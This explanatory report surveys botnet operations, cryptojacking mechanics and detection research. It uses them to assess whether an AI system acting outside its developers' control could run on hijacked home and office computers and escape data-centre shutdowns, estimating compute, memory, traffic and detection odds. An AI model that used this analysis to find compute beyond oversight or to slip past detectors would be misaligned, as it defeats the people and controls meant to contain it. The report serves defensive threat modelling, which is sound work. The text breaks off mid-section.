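# What botnet and cryptojacking detection shows about finding AI run on hijacked computers

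## How hijacked computers are put to work, and where they can be noticed

A botnet is a set of compromised machines that one operator can direct together. The machines can be home PCs, office laptops, phones, servers, or small devices such as routers and cameras. Malicious software gets in through an email attachment, a doctored download or an unpatched flaw, then follows the operator's instructions while the owner keeps using the machine. For more than two decades, criminals have used botnets to send spam, attack websites, rent out the machines' internet connections and, more recently, mine cryptocurrency.

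### How an operator directs a botnet

In the simplest design, every compromised machine contacts a command-and-control server, which the operator uses to send instructions. This is easy to run, but anyone who seizes the server, or the domain names that lead to it, cuts the operator off. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server because its machines pass instructions to one another.

Sality, a botnet that researchers first observed in 2003, worked in the second way. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped disable the network on 31 August 2026 and described the operation in *Peer Pressure* (2026). According to that account, each infected machine kept a short list of "super peers", infected machines that anyone could reach from the open internet, and checked every 40 minutes which of them were still online. The machines used these lists to pass on instructions.

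Defenders often use a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the connections that infected machines try to make to their operator. When a botnet relies on central servers, this mostly means taking over domain names. ITPro's *Task force silences massive Andromeda botnet* reports that investigators redirected more than 1,500 domains, and that Microsoft then logged about two million internet addresses in 48 hours. The number of addresses is not the number of machines, because a whole household usually shares one address and a laptop may use several in a day. Sality was harder to redirect because it had no single server, as Martin (2026) explains in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. CrowdStrike's team instead joined the network, which accepted any machine that answered correctly, and replaced the entries in the machines' lists of peers with sinkholes.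 Most of the infected machines were behind firewalls or routers that block contact from outside, so scanning the internet would have missed them, and the team had to wait for them to connect.

### What the machines do

By itself, the Sality botnet could only install more software. Over the years, its operator used it to steal passwords, distribute spam, provide proxy services and flood websites with traffic. Botnet operators generally take over machines first and can decide later what to use them for.

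In a flooding, or distributed denial-of-service, attack, thousands of machines send requests to one site until it stops responding. On 25 February 2022, a day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Sality's machines received software to flood a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the offensive against Kharkiv. Proxy traffic is harder to notice. A customer pays to route a connection through a victim's machine so that it seems to come from an ordinary home. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes a website that allegedly sold cybercriminals such access in 102 countries, using addresses obtained through malware.

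Spam, flooding and proxying mainly exploit a victim's internet connection. Cryptojacking, which means mining cryptocurrency on someone else's machine without permission, exploits the processor, so it is the closest large-scale precedent for running AI on other people's hardware. Not all cryptojacking involves a botnet. Tekiner, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, distinguish software installed on the victim's machine from scripts in web pages, which mine only while the visitor keeps the page open. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, examined 1.2 million malicious miners of the installed kind from 2007 to 2019 and traced their payments. They estimated that criminals had mined more than 4.3% of all Monero, the currency such miners favoured, earning about $58 million.

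### One mining job from start to finish

Miners add transactions to a cryptocurrency's public ledger in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner combines its contents with a number and puts them through a scrambling function called a hash. The result must be below a set threshold. Nobody knows a shortcut for finding a number that works, so miners try one after another, and the first to succeed gets a reward.

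A single PC could try for months and find nothing. Miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that hands out mining work to many machines and shares the reward among their owners' wallets. A technical explainer on a personal website, reaster.dev's *How pools dispatch work and miners send shares back*, sets out the exchange for Monero:

1. The mining program connects to the pool and logs in with a wallet address. On a hijacked machine, the wallet belongs to the criminal.
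2. The pool sends a job: about 76 bytes that describe the block, and a threshold. It alters the bytes slightly for each machine so that no two search the same ground.
3. The machine writes a trial number into four of those bytes, computes the hash and compares it with the threshold. Then it tries the next number.
4. When a hash falls below the threshold, the machine returns the number and the hash. This result is a "share". The pool adjusts the threshold to each machine's speed, typically so that a share turns up about every 30 seconds.
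5. The pool checks the share and credits the wallet. Very occasionally a share also meets the currency's own, far stricter threshold. The pool then has a block, and under the most common scheme it divides the reward according to the shares each wallet has recently earned.

Whenever another miner completes a block first, the pool sends out new jobs and the cycle starts again. Bitcoin's version uses different messages but has the same exchange of jobs and shares, as *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol* (2017) shows using 13 days of recorded traffic between one mining device and a large pool.

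Cryptocurrency mining suits scattered, unreliable machines because no machine needs an answer from any other. If an owner shuts a laptop, the operator loses a few seconds of searching and the rest of the network carries on. Ordinary hardware is enough, since Monero's hashing method, RandomX, favours general-purpose processors and needs about 2 gigabytes of memory in its fast mode or 256 megabytes in its slow one. Mining also needs little network traffic. The traffic that Shi, Lin and colleagues assembled for *CryptoCatch* (2026) includes an installed Monero miner that produced 22,111 packets in 984 minutes, or about 22 a minute, whereas loading a two-megabyte web page takes well over a thousand packets.

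### Where a defender can look

Even so, a miner leaves traces in several places, and a different party controls each of them.

| Place | What is visible there |
|---|---|
| The machine | Which programs run, and how hard the processor and graphics card work, especially when nobody is using them |
| The local network | Connections between the organisation's machines and the outside, and the domain names the machines look up |
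| The internet provider | Traffic on each subscriber's line, and who the subscriber is |
| The data-centre operator | The load on rented servers, their network use and unexpected jumps in a customer's bill |
| The botnet's own infrastructure | Infected machines calling in to a seized server or sinkhole, and payments from a pool to a wallet |

On the machine itself, the defence is usually an antivirus program or, in businesses, endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that records activity and raises alerts. An endpoint is any device at the edge of a network, such as a laptop, gaming PC, phone or server. This software has the closest view of the machine, but miners are hard for it to detect. It looks for harmful behaviour, and a miner does little except calculate, so it can pass for a demanding but legitimate application (Tekiner and colleagues). The software also has to be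 installed on every machine. *Cryptomining Makes Noise* (Caprolu, Raponi and colleagues, 2019) gives this as its main argument for monitoring the point where a company's network meets the internet, since a single monitor there covers every device.

Network observers rarely store all traffic. They keep flow records, which summarise a connection (addresses, times, bytes, packets) without its content. Encryption hides the content anyway, and Shi and colleagues note that most mining pools now offer it. Observers can still see the pattern of small messages going to the same destination for hours or days. An internet provider can see similar patterns across millions of homes, and only the provider can readily match an address to a customer. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation has therefore been working with providers to notify Sality's victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality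 Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

### What a detection rate measures

Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and 100 of them secretly mine cryptocurrency for a criminal. A detector flags 98 of those 100, but also 99 of the 9,900 clean ones.

The detector's recall, the share of real cases it flags, is 98%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 98 out of 197, or about half. Dwell time is the time between a break-in and its discovery. If the criminal got into one of the computers on 1 March and the company found out on 10 April, the dwell time for that computer was 40 days.

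Now suppose that only 10 of the 10,000 computers are mining. Recall and the false-positive rate stay as they were, but precision drops to about 9%, because the clean machines still produce some 100 false alarms. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, ran into this effect with standard machine-learning detectors. On a test set where fewer than 3% of the records were attacks, most of their models had a recall of 96.6% and a false-positive rate of only 3.8%, and still more than half of their alarms were false. (The records came from networked household and building devices under various attacks. No public dataset of mining in the cloud exists.)

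People use "detection rate" for at least three quantities, and much confusion comes from sliding between them:

- the share of test samples that a detector catches, which is recall in a laboratory
- the share of infected machines in the world that somebody finds
- the share of whole botnets that somebody exposes

Nearly all published detection rates come from laboratory tests, and they can fall steeply outside the lab. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this drop most clearly in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. They tested three published methods that judge a program by what it does while running. In sandboxes, the isolated environments where researchers run suspicious files, these methods caught about 95% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. On recordings that an antivirus company had made on real endpoints, they caught about 17%. Training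 the detectors on recordings from real endpoints as well raised this to about 49%.

Part of the drop occurs because security products run blocklists and other quick checks first, which remove the easy cases and leave only the hard ones for the behavioural detector. Accounting for this alone lowered recall from 95% to about 60%. The same program also behaves differently from one computer to the next. And since much malware stops its activity when it detects a sandbox, the detectors had learned to treat a very short recording as suspicious, which doesn't help on a real machine. The 17% and 49% apply to malware of all kinds, not just miners, that had already slipped past a security product, so they are not the success rates of a complete product. They do show, however, that laboratory results can't be taken as field results.

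Detectors also do worse on new types of attack. When Chakravorty and Elsayed split an older collection of network attacks at random into training and test data, their models were more than 99.5% accurate. On the collection's official test set, which includes types of attack missing from the training data, accuracy was 77 to 80%.

A detector that performs perfectly in the lab would still miss every infected machine it isn't installed on. If a detector has 98% recall in the field, but only half of the infected machines run it and their owners act on half of the alerts, about 25% of the infected machines get cleaned.

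Exposing a botnet is also different from finding the infected machines in it. Researchers had known of the Sality botnet since 2003, yet in 2026 its operator could still send software to more than 15,000 infected machines. The Department of Justice says the owners were typically unaware. Conversely, a technician can wipe one infected PC after another without learning that they belonged to the same network. No one can calculate the third rate directly, because no one can count undiscovered botnets.

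### Could AI run on hijacked machines unnoticed?

An operator who can install a miner on a hijacked computer can install other software, including a trained AI model. The operator might be a person who wants free computing power or a model without a provider's safeguards, or an AI system acting outside its developers' control. Could either of them run AI models on such machines without anyone finding out?

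Whether defenders can find AI running on hijacked computers matters to proposals that would limit a dangerous AI by denying it computing power. Governments could track the most advanced chips, cloud companies could check who their customers are, and a data-centre operator could switch off the servers running the system. These measures all depend on the hardware having a known owner who cooperates. They would not reach hijacked computers in homes and offices, and a system that kept working there could survive the shutdown of every data centre it had used. How serious this risk is depends on how quickly defenders find such networks and on whether the machines could do useful AI work at all. Large models need far more memory than cryptocurrency mining software does and, when split across machines, far more traffic between them.

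## What AI work on hijacked machines would need

Someone who controls hijacked machines could run a small AI model independently on each one, split a large model across several, or train a model on many together. Running small models independently works almost as well on scattered, unreliable hardware as mining does. Splitting or training a model across machines depends on fast, steady connections between them, which mining never needs.

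| Workload | Memory on each machine | Processor and power | Network traffic | If a machine drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining Monero | 0.25 to 2 GB | Ordinary processor, always busy; about 100 watts | Under 50 MB a day | A few seconds of searching lost |
| Small model on one machine | 4 to 24 GB | Graphics card for good speed; up to about 450 watts | One download of 4 to 20 GB, then only text | One answer lost |
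| Large model split across a dozen machines | About 20 GB | Graphics card that often waits for the others | Constant messages between machines | The whole chain stops |
| Training across machines | 24 GB on the graphics card, plus 80 GB of ordinary memory | Graphics card working for weeks | About 200 GB a day | Others carry on; a replacement needs hours to catch up |

These figures are rough. The wattages are typical ratings for desktop parts, and the other AI figures come from the examples below.

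### A small model on one machine

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters. Running the model to produce output (inference) means doing arithmetic with those numbers, so the computer has to hold all of them in memory. The memory they take up is the number of parameters times the number of bits used for each. Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding the parameters to about 4 bits each makes the file roughly a quarter as large but somewhat lowers the quality of the model's output.

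Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a freely downloadable model with 32 billion parameters, takes up about 65 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 20 GB at 4 bits. (Exactly 4 bits would give 16 GB, but the format stores some parameters more precisely.) A 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up just under 4 GB. The program file that installed WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, was about 3.6 MB, so the 20 GB model is about 5,500 times as large. Downloading that model takes about 27 minutes at 100 megabits per second, and sending it to 100,000 machines would transfer 2 million gigabytes.

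Once the model is in memory, its speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read that memory. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and for each token the computer reads through practically all the parameters. A top gaming graphics card (GPU) reads roughly 1,000 GB a second, so it can produce at most about 50 tokens a second from a 20 GB model. The main memory of an ordinary desktop might manage 60 GB a second, which gives 3 tokens a second, or about 15 with the 4 GB model. (Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token. They run faster, but the whole file still has to fit in memory.)

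An operator would therefore have to choose between running good models on a few machines and weak models on many. A 20 GB model needs a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, because the text it is processing also takes up memory, and few home PCs have such a card. On past trends, a single top gaming card can run models about as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, so a model that fits on one can still be capable. A 4 GB model is weaker but can run on nearly any recent laptop.

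A top gaming card draws up to about 450 watts at full load, several times what a desktop processor uses for mining. Unlike a miner, a model is idle between requests, though it still occupies memory. If the owner starts a game that needs the same memory, the game will probably stutter. An operator who wanted the most from each machine would keep it processing requests all day, and its load would resemble a miner's.

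Apart from the model download, running a model produces little traffic. Fifty tokens a second is about 200 bytes of text per second, or 17 MB a day. The Monero miner in Shi and colleagues' data sent 22 packets a minute, which is at most 50 MB a day. A model that browses the web or attacks other computers would produce more traffic, as would any program doing those things.

Analysts of autonomous hacking agents, AI systems that could run a cyberattack for weeks without human help, think such an agent could get its computing power from a botnet of gaming PCs, much as cryptocurrency miners do. But they expect mixed hardware and slow, inconsistent throughput to make this harder. For small models, these problems are a nuisance because some machines answer in seconds and others in minutes, but the problems matter far more when machines have to work together.

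Little research exists on botnets that run AI. *AIBot* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a botnet for distributed AI computing. The paper is theoretical and appeared about two months before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about whether home PCs could run today's language models. *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026) reports that a seller on an underground forum advertised a botnet for AI work in July 2026 but gave no proof that it existed.

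### A large model split across machines

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 812 GB at 16 bits each and about 200 GB at 4 bits. Neither version fits on a gaming PC. But a model works in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input, so a dozen PCs with 24 GB graphics cards could hold the 4-bit version between them. Each PC would compute its own layers and send the result to the next.

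These hand-offs can be large. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin works through an example with a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Pluralis is a company that trains models over the internet. For a text of about 4,000 tokens, each hand-off is a block of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 4 bytes each. That is 67 MB, which takes about 5 seconds to send at 100 Mbps. With a hand-off after each of the model's 32 layers, one pass through the model takes nearly 3 minutes, compared with 0.18 seconds over the links inside a data centre. Putting several layers on each machine reduces the number of hand-offs, but even 11 would take about a minute.

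Reading a long prompt involves hand-offs of this size. When the model writes the answer, each hand-off covers only one new token, which in Snewin's example is about 16 kilobytes and takes around a millisecond to send. Network delay is then what slows the model down. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to get from one machine to the next, each token spends about half a second in transit across 12 machines, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 minutes. The chain can handle many requests at once, which raises its total output but doesn't make any one answer arrive sooner.

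A chain is also fragile. If each of the 12 machines has a 5% chance of going offline in a given hour, the chance that all of them stay online for the hour is 54%. A spare machine can take over, but it must already hold the right layers and must redo the calculations whose results the lost machine held in memory.

The machines must also be able to connect to one another. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls and address-sharing routers among the main obstacles to AI training over the public internet. Like most of Sality's machines, a hijacked PC behind such a barrier can make outgoing connections, which is all a miner needs, but another infected machine cannot simply connect to it. Passing the data through a machine that everyone can reach gets around this, but adds delay and puts a heavy load on that machine.

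### Training across machines

Training repeats a cycle many thousands of times. The computers run the model on a batch of text, work out how to change each parameter so that the model predicts the text better, and apply the changes. The simplest way to share this work is to give every machine a full copy of the model and its own part of the batch. The machines then average their changes so that all the copies stay identical. After every batch, each machine therefore has to send and receive one number for each of the model's parameters.

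Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows why training a large model by exchanging the changes after every update fails on home connections, which typically upload at about 60 Mbps. Its example is DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 updates to train. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving the changes for one update would take about 8 days, so the whole training would take about 5,000 years.

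Developers have found ways for machines to communicate less often and send less each time. In DiLoCo, each machine trains its own copy of the model for as many as 500 steps before the machines average their results, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Developers also round the changes that machines send to 8 or 4 bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange, and the savings from these methods multiply. But the loss of quality grows with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that with 10,000 copies, the same result would take six times as much computation.

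INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained across several continents, combined DiLoCo with 8-bit rounding. According to Epoch AI, its machines computed on their own for about 38 minutes and then spent about 7 minutes synchronising. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the average synchronising time as 8.3 minutes.

On a home connection, each exchange in that cycle would take about 44 minutes. Ten billion parameters at 8 bits each make 10 GB, which takes about 22 minutes to upload at 60 Mbps, and the usual method of averaging makes each machine send nearly twice that much. Participants in INTELLECT-1 computed for 38 minutes between exchanges, but each had eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. A gaming PC with a tenth of the speed of one H100 would need about 50 hours for the same work, so a 44-minute upload would add little to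 each cycle.

Memory is the bigger obstacle for a home PC. Training requires storing the parameters, the proposed changes to them, and some running averages, which typically take about 16 bytes per parameter in total. A 10-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 160 GB, nearly seven times what a 24 GB graphics card holds.

#### Training on consumer graphics cards

Pluralis deals with the memory problem by splitting the model so that each machine trains only a few layers. In the run Snewin describes, more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, some on connections as slow as 80 Mbps, helped train a 7.5-billion-parameter model. The company redesigned the model to make its hand-offs about 100 times smaller, which cut the 5 seconds in Snewin's example to 0.05. Machines left so often that in some rounds a machine could average its results with only 10% of its peers.

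*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Pluralis run, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, in which 330 outside machines helped to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters. At most about 60 of them took part at any time. The run processed text at 63% of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the model learned almost as well as a comparison model trained in a data centre.

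The 330 machines were far from typical home PCs, though. To join, a machine needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM, a 200 Mbps connection and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Half of the machines had more than 500 GB of RAM, and 22% used the L40S, a data-centre card. Pluralis also kept the first and last parts of the model on its own machines, and had at least four machines running each remaining part. When its engineers simulated connections of 50 and 100 Mbps, a range that includes typical home upload speeds, failures became more common.

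Going by Avraham and colleagues' figures, an outside machine sent roughly 20 Mbps around the clock even with the compression, or about 200 GB a day. That is about 4,000 times the most the Monero miner could have produced, and a third of the upload capacity of a typical home line. About every 17 minutes, the machine also exchanged about 180 MB to keep its part of the model synchronized with other copies.

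Above the 200 Mbps minimum, extra bandwidth did not affect how much work a machine did. Delay seemed to matter more. The machines with the longest delays completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest. Some of that gap comes from the hardware, because half of the machines with the shortest delays had L40S cards and none of those with the longest did.

The run also shows how turnover affects training. A newcomer spent 500 training steps, or about 7 hours at roughly 50 seconds a step, bringing its part of the model up to date before its work counted. If a home PC that is on for 8 hours a day had to start again each day, it would spend nearly all that time catching up. When many participants left at once, around step 40,000, training got worse but recovered within a few thousand steps.

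Larger models have so far needed much better hardware. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was also trained over the internet, and anyone could take part. Participants compressed the data they sent 146-fold, so they could compute for 20 minutes and then communicate for only 70 seconds. Uploads were limited to 110 Mbps, which an ordinary internet connection could handle. The finished model did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. But there were never more than 20 contributors at a time, and Lidin and colleagues expected each to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer and faster than the H100, so an ordinary PC would not be enough.

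#### Willing participants and unwilling ones

All of these projects used willing participants. Volunteers join if they have a suitable machine, and they install the right software, open their firewalls and leave the computer on. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reviews an early example in which volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a training run that would have taken over three months on a server with eight graphics cards. A botnet operator has to use whatever machines the malware reaches, and their owners may switch them off, start a game or run a virus scan. But the operator can install the same software on every machine without asking anyone, and doesn't pay for electricity.

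Experts disagree about how far training over the internet can go. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, calls it almost impossible to train a leading model on a network of ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI's later analysis is more optimistic about the technology, concluding that bandwidth probably won't be the limit and that the main difficulty is gathering enough computing power. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading models. The Pluralis and Covenant runs of 2026 support Epoch AI's conclusion about bandwidth, but none comes near the scale Erdil had in mind.

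Both sources suggest that reinforcement learning is the kind of training best suited to scattered machines. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing time, but each attempt is independent of the others, and a machine can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. Generating attempts is much like running a small model on one machine, except that the machine periodically needs a fresh copy of the parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, each copy would be another 20 GB.

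### How much computing power a botnet could supply

To compare a botnet with a data centre, it helps to express both in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. For a very large botnet, the sum might look like this:

1,000,000 machines × 10% with a usable graphics card × 0.1 of an H100 per card × one third of the day × 30% efficiency = 1,000 H100-equivalents

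Every input here is an assumption. A million machines is far more than the roughly 15,000 that Sality still had in 2026. The 10% is a guess at how many owners have a graphics card useful for AI. The best gaming cards have about a fifth of an H100's speed and most have much less, so 0.1 is somewhat generous. One third of the day allows for machines that are off or in use. Efficiency means output relative to the same chips in a data centre. The 30% for hijacked machines is also a guess, set below the 63% that Avraham and colleagues reached with machines that had to meet minimum requirements for hardware and connection.

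The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Case | Machines | With a usable card | H100s per card | Share of day | Efficiency | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 1/3 | 30% | 1,000 |
| Sality's size in 2026 | 15,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 1/3 | 30% | 15 |
| Only cards with 24 GB or more | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.2 | 1/3 | 30% | 200 |
| Everything less favourable | 100,000 | 3% | 0.05 | 1/4 | 10% | 4 |
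| Everything more favourable | 1,000,000 | 30% | 0.2 | 1/2 | 60% | 18,000 |

The largest data centres each had about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The starting case is a third of 1% of that, and the most favourable case is 6%. With the other starting assumptions unchanged, a botnet would need 300 million machines to match one such site. A botnet the size of Sality would supply about as much computing power as two servers with eight H100s each.

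The starting case assumes 100,000 usable graphics cards, more than a third of the number that Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had at its peak. Folding@home's participants let it use their computers to simulate how proteins move. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), it had 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak, and the graphics cards did about 94% of the work.

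Epoch AI calculates that a network with Folding@home's peak speed, 2.43 billion billion operations a second, could do about as much computation in 100 days as went into GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues warn against such direct conversions, because protein simulation and AI put very different demands on a chip. Folding@home also gave each computer a separate piece of work, so it doesn't show whether those machines could have trained a model together. The machines in the 2026 Pluralis run did train a model together, but they added up to only about 40 H100-equivalents, including the company's own machines.

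The total can also mislead, because 1,000 H100-equivalents spread over 100,000 homes can't do everything that 1,000 H100s in one building can. The analysis of autonomous hacking agents estimates that the first such agent would need tens to hundreds of H100s. The starting case exceeds that amount, but the estimate is for a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a single copy would take up 500 to 5,000 GB, so an operator would have to split it across 25 to 250 gaming PCs, which would cause delays and breakdowns.

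Small models avoid that problem. If 1% of a million hijacked machines had a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and were available for a third of the day, about 3,300 independent copies of a 32-billion-parameter model could run at any moment. Running small models this way is the most practical AI workload considered here for a botnet. It also produces the least network traffic, so defenders would have to rely more on evidence from the machines themselves.

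## Detection on the machine itself

A hidden miner is usually detected on the host machine in one of four ways. Security software may recognise its file, flag its behaviour, or identify the pattern of its calculations using counters built into the processor. If the software misses it, the owner may notice that the computer has become hot, loud or slow.

### Matching known files

When a file arrives or a program starts, antivirus software computes a short fingerprint of the file and looks it up in a list of known malware. It also searches the file for fragments of code that analysts have found in earlier malware. If either check finds a match, the software blocks the file before it runs. These checks are quick and rarely raise false alarms, but they find only malware that analysts have already catalogued.

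Criminals tend to reuse the same few mining programs. A favourite is XMRig, a free, open-source Monero miner that many people run legitimately. Because miners have legitimate uses, security companies often class them as "potentially unwanted applications" rather than outright malware. Even a small change gives a file a new fingerprint, which makes miners harder to catalogue. According to Tekiner and colleagues, 30% of the 1.2 million miners that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil collected were disguised.

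In *How You Get Shot in the Back*, Hong, Yang and colleagues measured how much such lists miss, though only for miners in web pages, not installed ones. In 2018 they visited 853,936 pages on the 100,000 most popular websites and on sites linked from them, and found hidden miners on 2,770 sites. The blocklists then in wide use would have missed 53.9% of these. More than a fifth of the web domains behind the miners lasted less than nine days, while maintainers updated the blocklists only every 10 to 20 days.

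### Watching what a program does

Hong and colleagues found those miners by their behaviour. One test measured the share of a page's running time spent on hashing. That share was under 0.5% for nearly all of the 100 most popular sites, so the researchers flagged any page above 10%. The other test looked for pages that repeatedly ran the same chain of functions, as a miner must. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand, and all of them were mining.

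Tekiner and colleagues list this detector's recall as 100%. But the hand check measured precision, not recall, and the researchers behind the detector accept that it may have missed some miners.

For installed programs, security software records which program started which, what files each one writes, and whether it sets itself to start when the computer does. It may also record system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or give up its turn on the processor. The software then uses a model trained on recordings of miners and harmless programs to check whether a new recording looks like mining. If it does, the software stops the program or alerts somebody.

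*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of this kind for Linux servers. To save computation, it starts with a rough tally of all the system calls on a machine, and a neural network checks whether the mix suggests mining. The detector examines individual programs only if the mix does suggest mining, using the last 30 to 90 seconds of each program's calls. The whole process takes about 85 seconds. Monitoring raised average processor use from 0.29% to 0.35%.

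The researchers obtained 139 real miners from the second half of 2021, of which 123 would run. The harmless programs were three web servers and two databases, all under heavy artificial load. Given 30 seconds of calls, the better of two neural networks caught 93.6% of the recordings from one group of miners and 98.4% from the other, and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the harmless recordings. Slowing the miners down made almost no difference. By contrast, a detector that looked only at processor use did very well against miners using half the processor or more, but failed badly against those using a quarter or less.

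These results are good, but they come from a narrow set of programs. Of the 123 miners, 100 belonged to a single family. In the test of the first stage, the training and test data came from different minutes of the same five-minute runs, so the network had already been trained on every miner in the test. The harmless programs included none that compute heavily for hours, such as video encoding, scientific simulation or AI.

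Park and colleagues also tested an older detector, which performed much worse on their miners than its published figures suggested. Darabian and colleagues had trained neural networks on the system calls of miners from 2018. Tekiner and colleagues give the detector's accuracy as 99% and its false-positive rate as 0.6%. The code was not public, so Park's team rebuilt the detector from its description. The type of network behind the 99% figure caught about 75% of their miners, and another type caught about 93%. Because a competing team rebuilt the detector, their version may have been less accurate than the original, but differences between the newer miners and those from 2018 probably also lowered the detection rates.

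### Reading the processor's counters

Processors contain counters that engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. These counters record events such as completed instructions, failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory, and wrong guesses about which instruction will come next. A modern processor can count more than a hundred kinds of event, but usually only about four to six at a time. A miner repeats one calculation over and over, so its counts settle into a steady pattern. Disguising the miner's file doesn't change that pattern much, because the processor still does the same work.

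Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, reads these counters through Intel's Threat Detection Technology. In a 2022 account, Microsoft describes how the two caught a new version of a miner called Mehcrypt:

1. The victim opened an archive file, which started a script. The script copied itself to the disk and arranged to restart with the computer.
2. The script contacted a command-and-control server and then ran its mining code under cover of a legitimate Windows program.
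3. Processor use jumped to the maximum and stayed there. Intel's software read the counters, and its machine-learning model matched the pattern to mining. (The model can run on the graphics unit inside the processor, so that constant checking doesn't slow the computer down.)
4. Defender combined this signal with other evidence, including the fact that one program had inserted code into another.
5. Defender stopped the program, and the version for businesses raised an alert.

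The counters were therefore only part of the evidence against this miner. Microsoft gives neither a recall nor a false-positive rate for the combination. The combination works only on Intel processors, from the sixth-generation Core series onwards, so it can't be used on a PC with an AMD processor.

Tekiner and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which Gangwal and colleagues used counters to tell miners from everyday computer tasks, with a recall of 97.8% and a precision of 99.7%.

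#### The dispute over counters

Other researchers doubt that counters can identify malware at all. In *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) point out that several earlier studies had put recordings of the same program into both the training and test data, so their detectors were tested on programs they had already seen. Many had also run the programs in virtual machines, simulated computers in which the counters give different readings from those on a physical machine.

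The researchers then ran 962 harmless and 962 malicious programs on real computers, and tested each detector only on programs that were not in its training data. More than 20% of the alarms were false. They calculated that, at that rate, a detector would flag 264 of the programs that come with Windows 7. Half the programs in the test were malware, so a far larger share of alarms would be false on an ordinary computer.

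Their more basic objection is that the counters measure the processor's work, which can be the same for malicious and legitimate programs. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files to extort money, while an owner might encrypt the same files for privacy. Whether the encryption is a crime depends on who holds the key, which the counters don't record.

Das, Werner and colleagues, in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*, found that counter readings are unreliable. A program can produce different counts each time it runs, because other programs interrupt it and some processors overcount certain events. In one minute, the processor switched to or from one malware sample so often that a common way of reading the counters would have corrupted about 15% of the measurements. Of 41 security papers that relied on counters, only four mentioned that the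 readings vary. Das and colleagues conclude that counters are too unreliable to be the only evidence in this kind of detection.

In a follow-up, *A Cautionary Tale*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) write that many researchers have since avoided the faults the team had criticised. But the results have not obviously improved. In *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters*, first presented in 2024, Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 kinds of classifier on equal numbers of harmless and malicious samples. One of the best was right 82% of the time with 16 kinds of hardware event, and 79 to 80% of the time with four, the number an Intel processor can count at once.

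All of these studies dealt with malware in general. Miners are easier to detect because the counters measure calculation, and mining is a specific kind of calculation, whereas malware in general is not. The counters can plausibly show that a computer is mining but not whether its owner agreed to it, which is why Defender needs the other evidence.

*Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (Sermchaiwong, 2025) presents a more direct way to detect the mining calculation. The method traces how the result of each instruction feeds into later ones, then searches the resulting graph for the repeated structure of a known mining algorithm. However a miner is rewritten, it still has to compute the same hash. The test was small and covered only in-browser mining, with 29 web applications, 6 miners and 30 disguised versions of miners.

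### From the laboratory to live use

Gomes and Correia's *Cryptojacking Detection with CPU Usage Metrics* provides the clearest example of a detector failing outside the laboratory. They ran a browser miner at four speeds, with and without somebody using the computer, and also recorded the computer without a miner. Their best classifier used one minute of processor use and had a recall of 97.9% and a false-positive rate of 1.2%.

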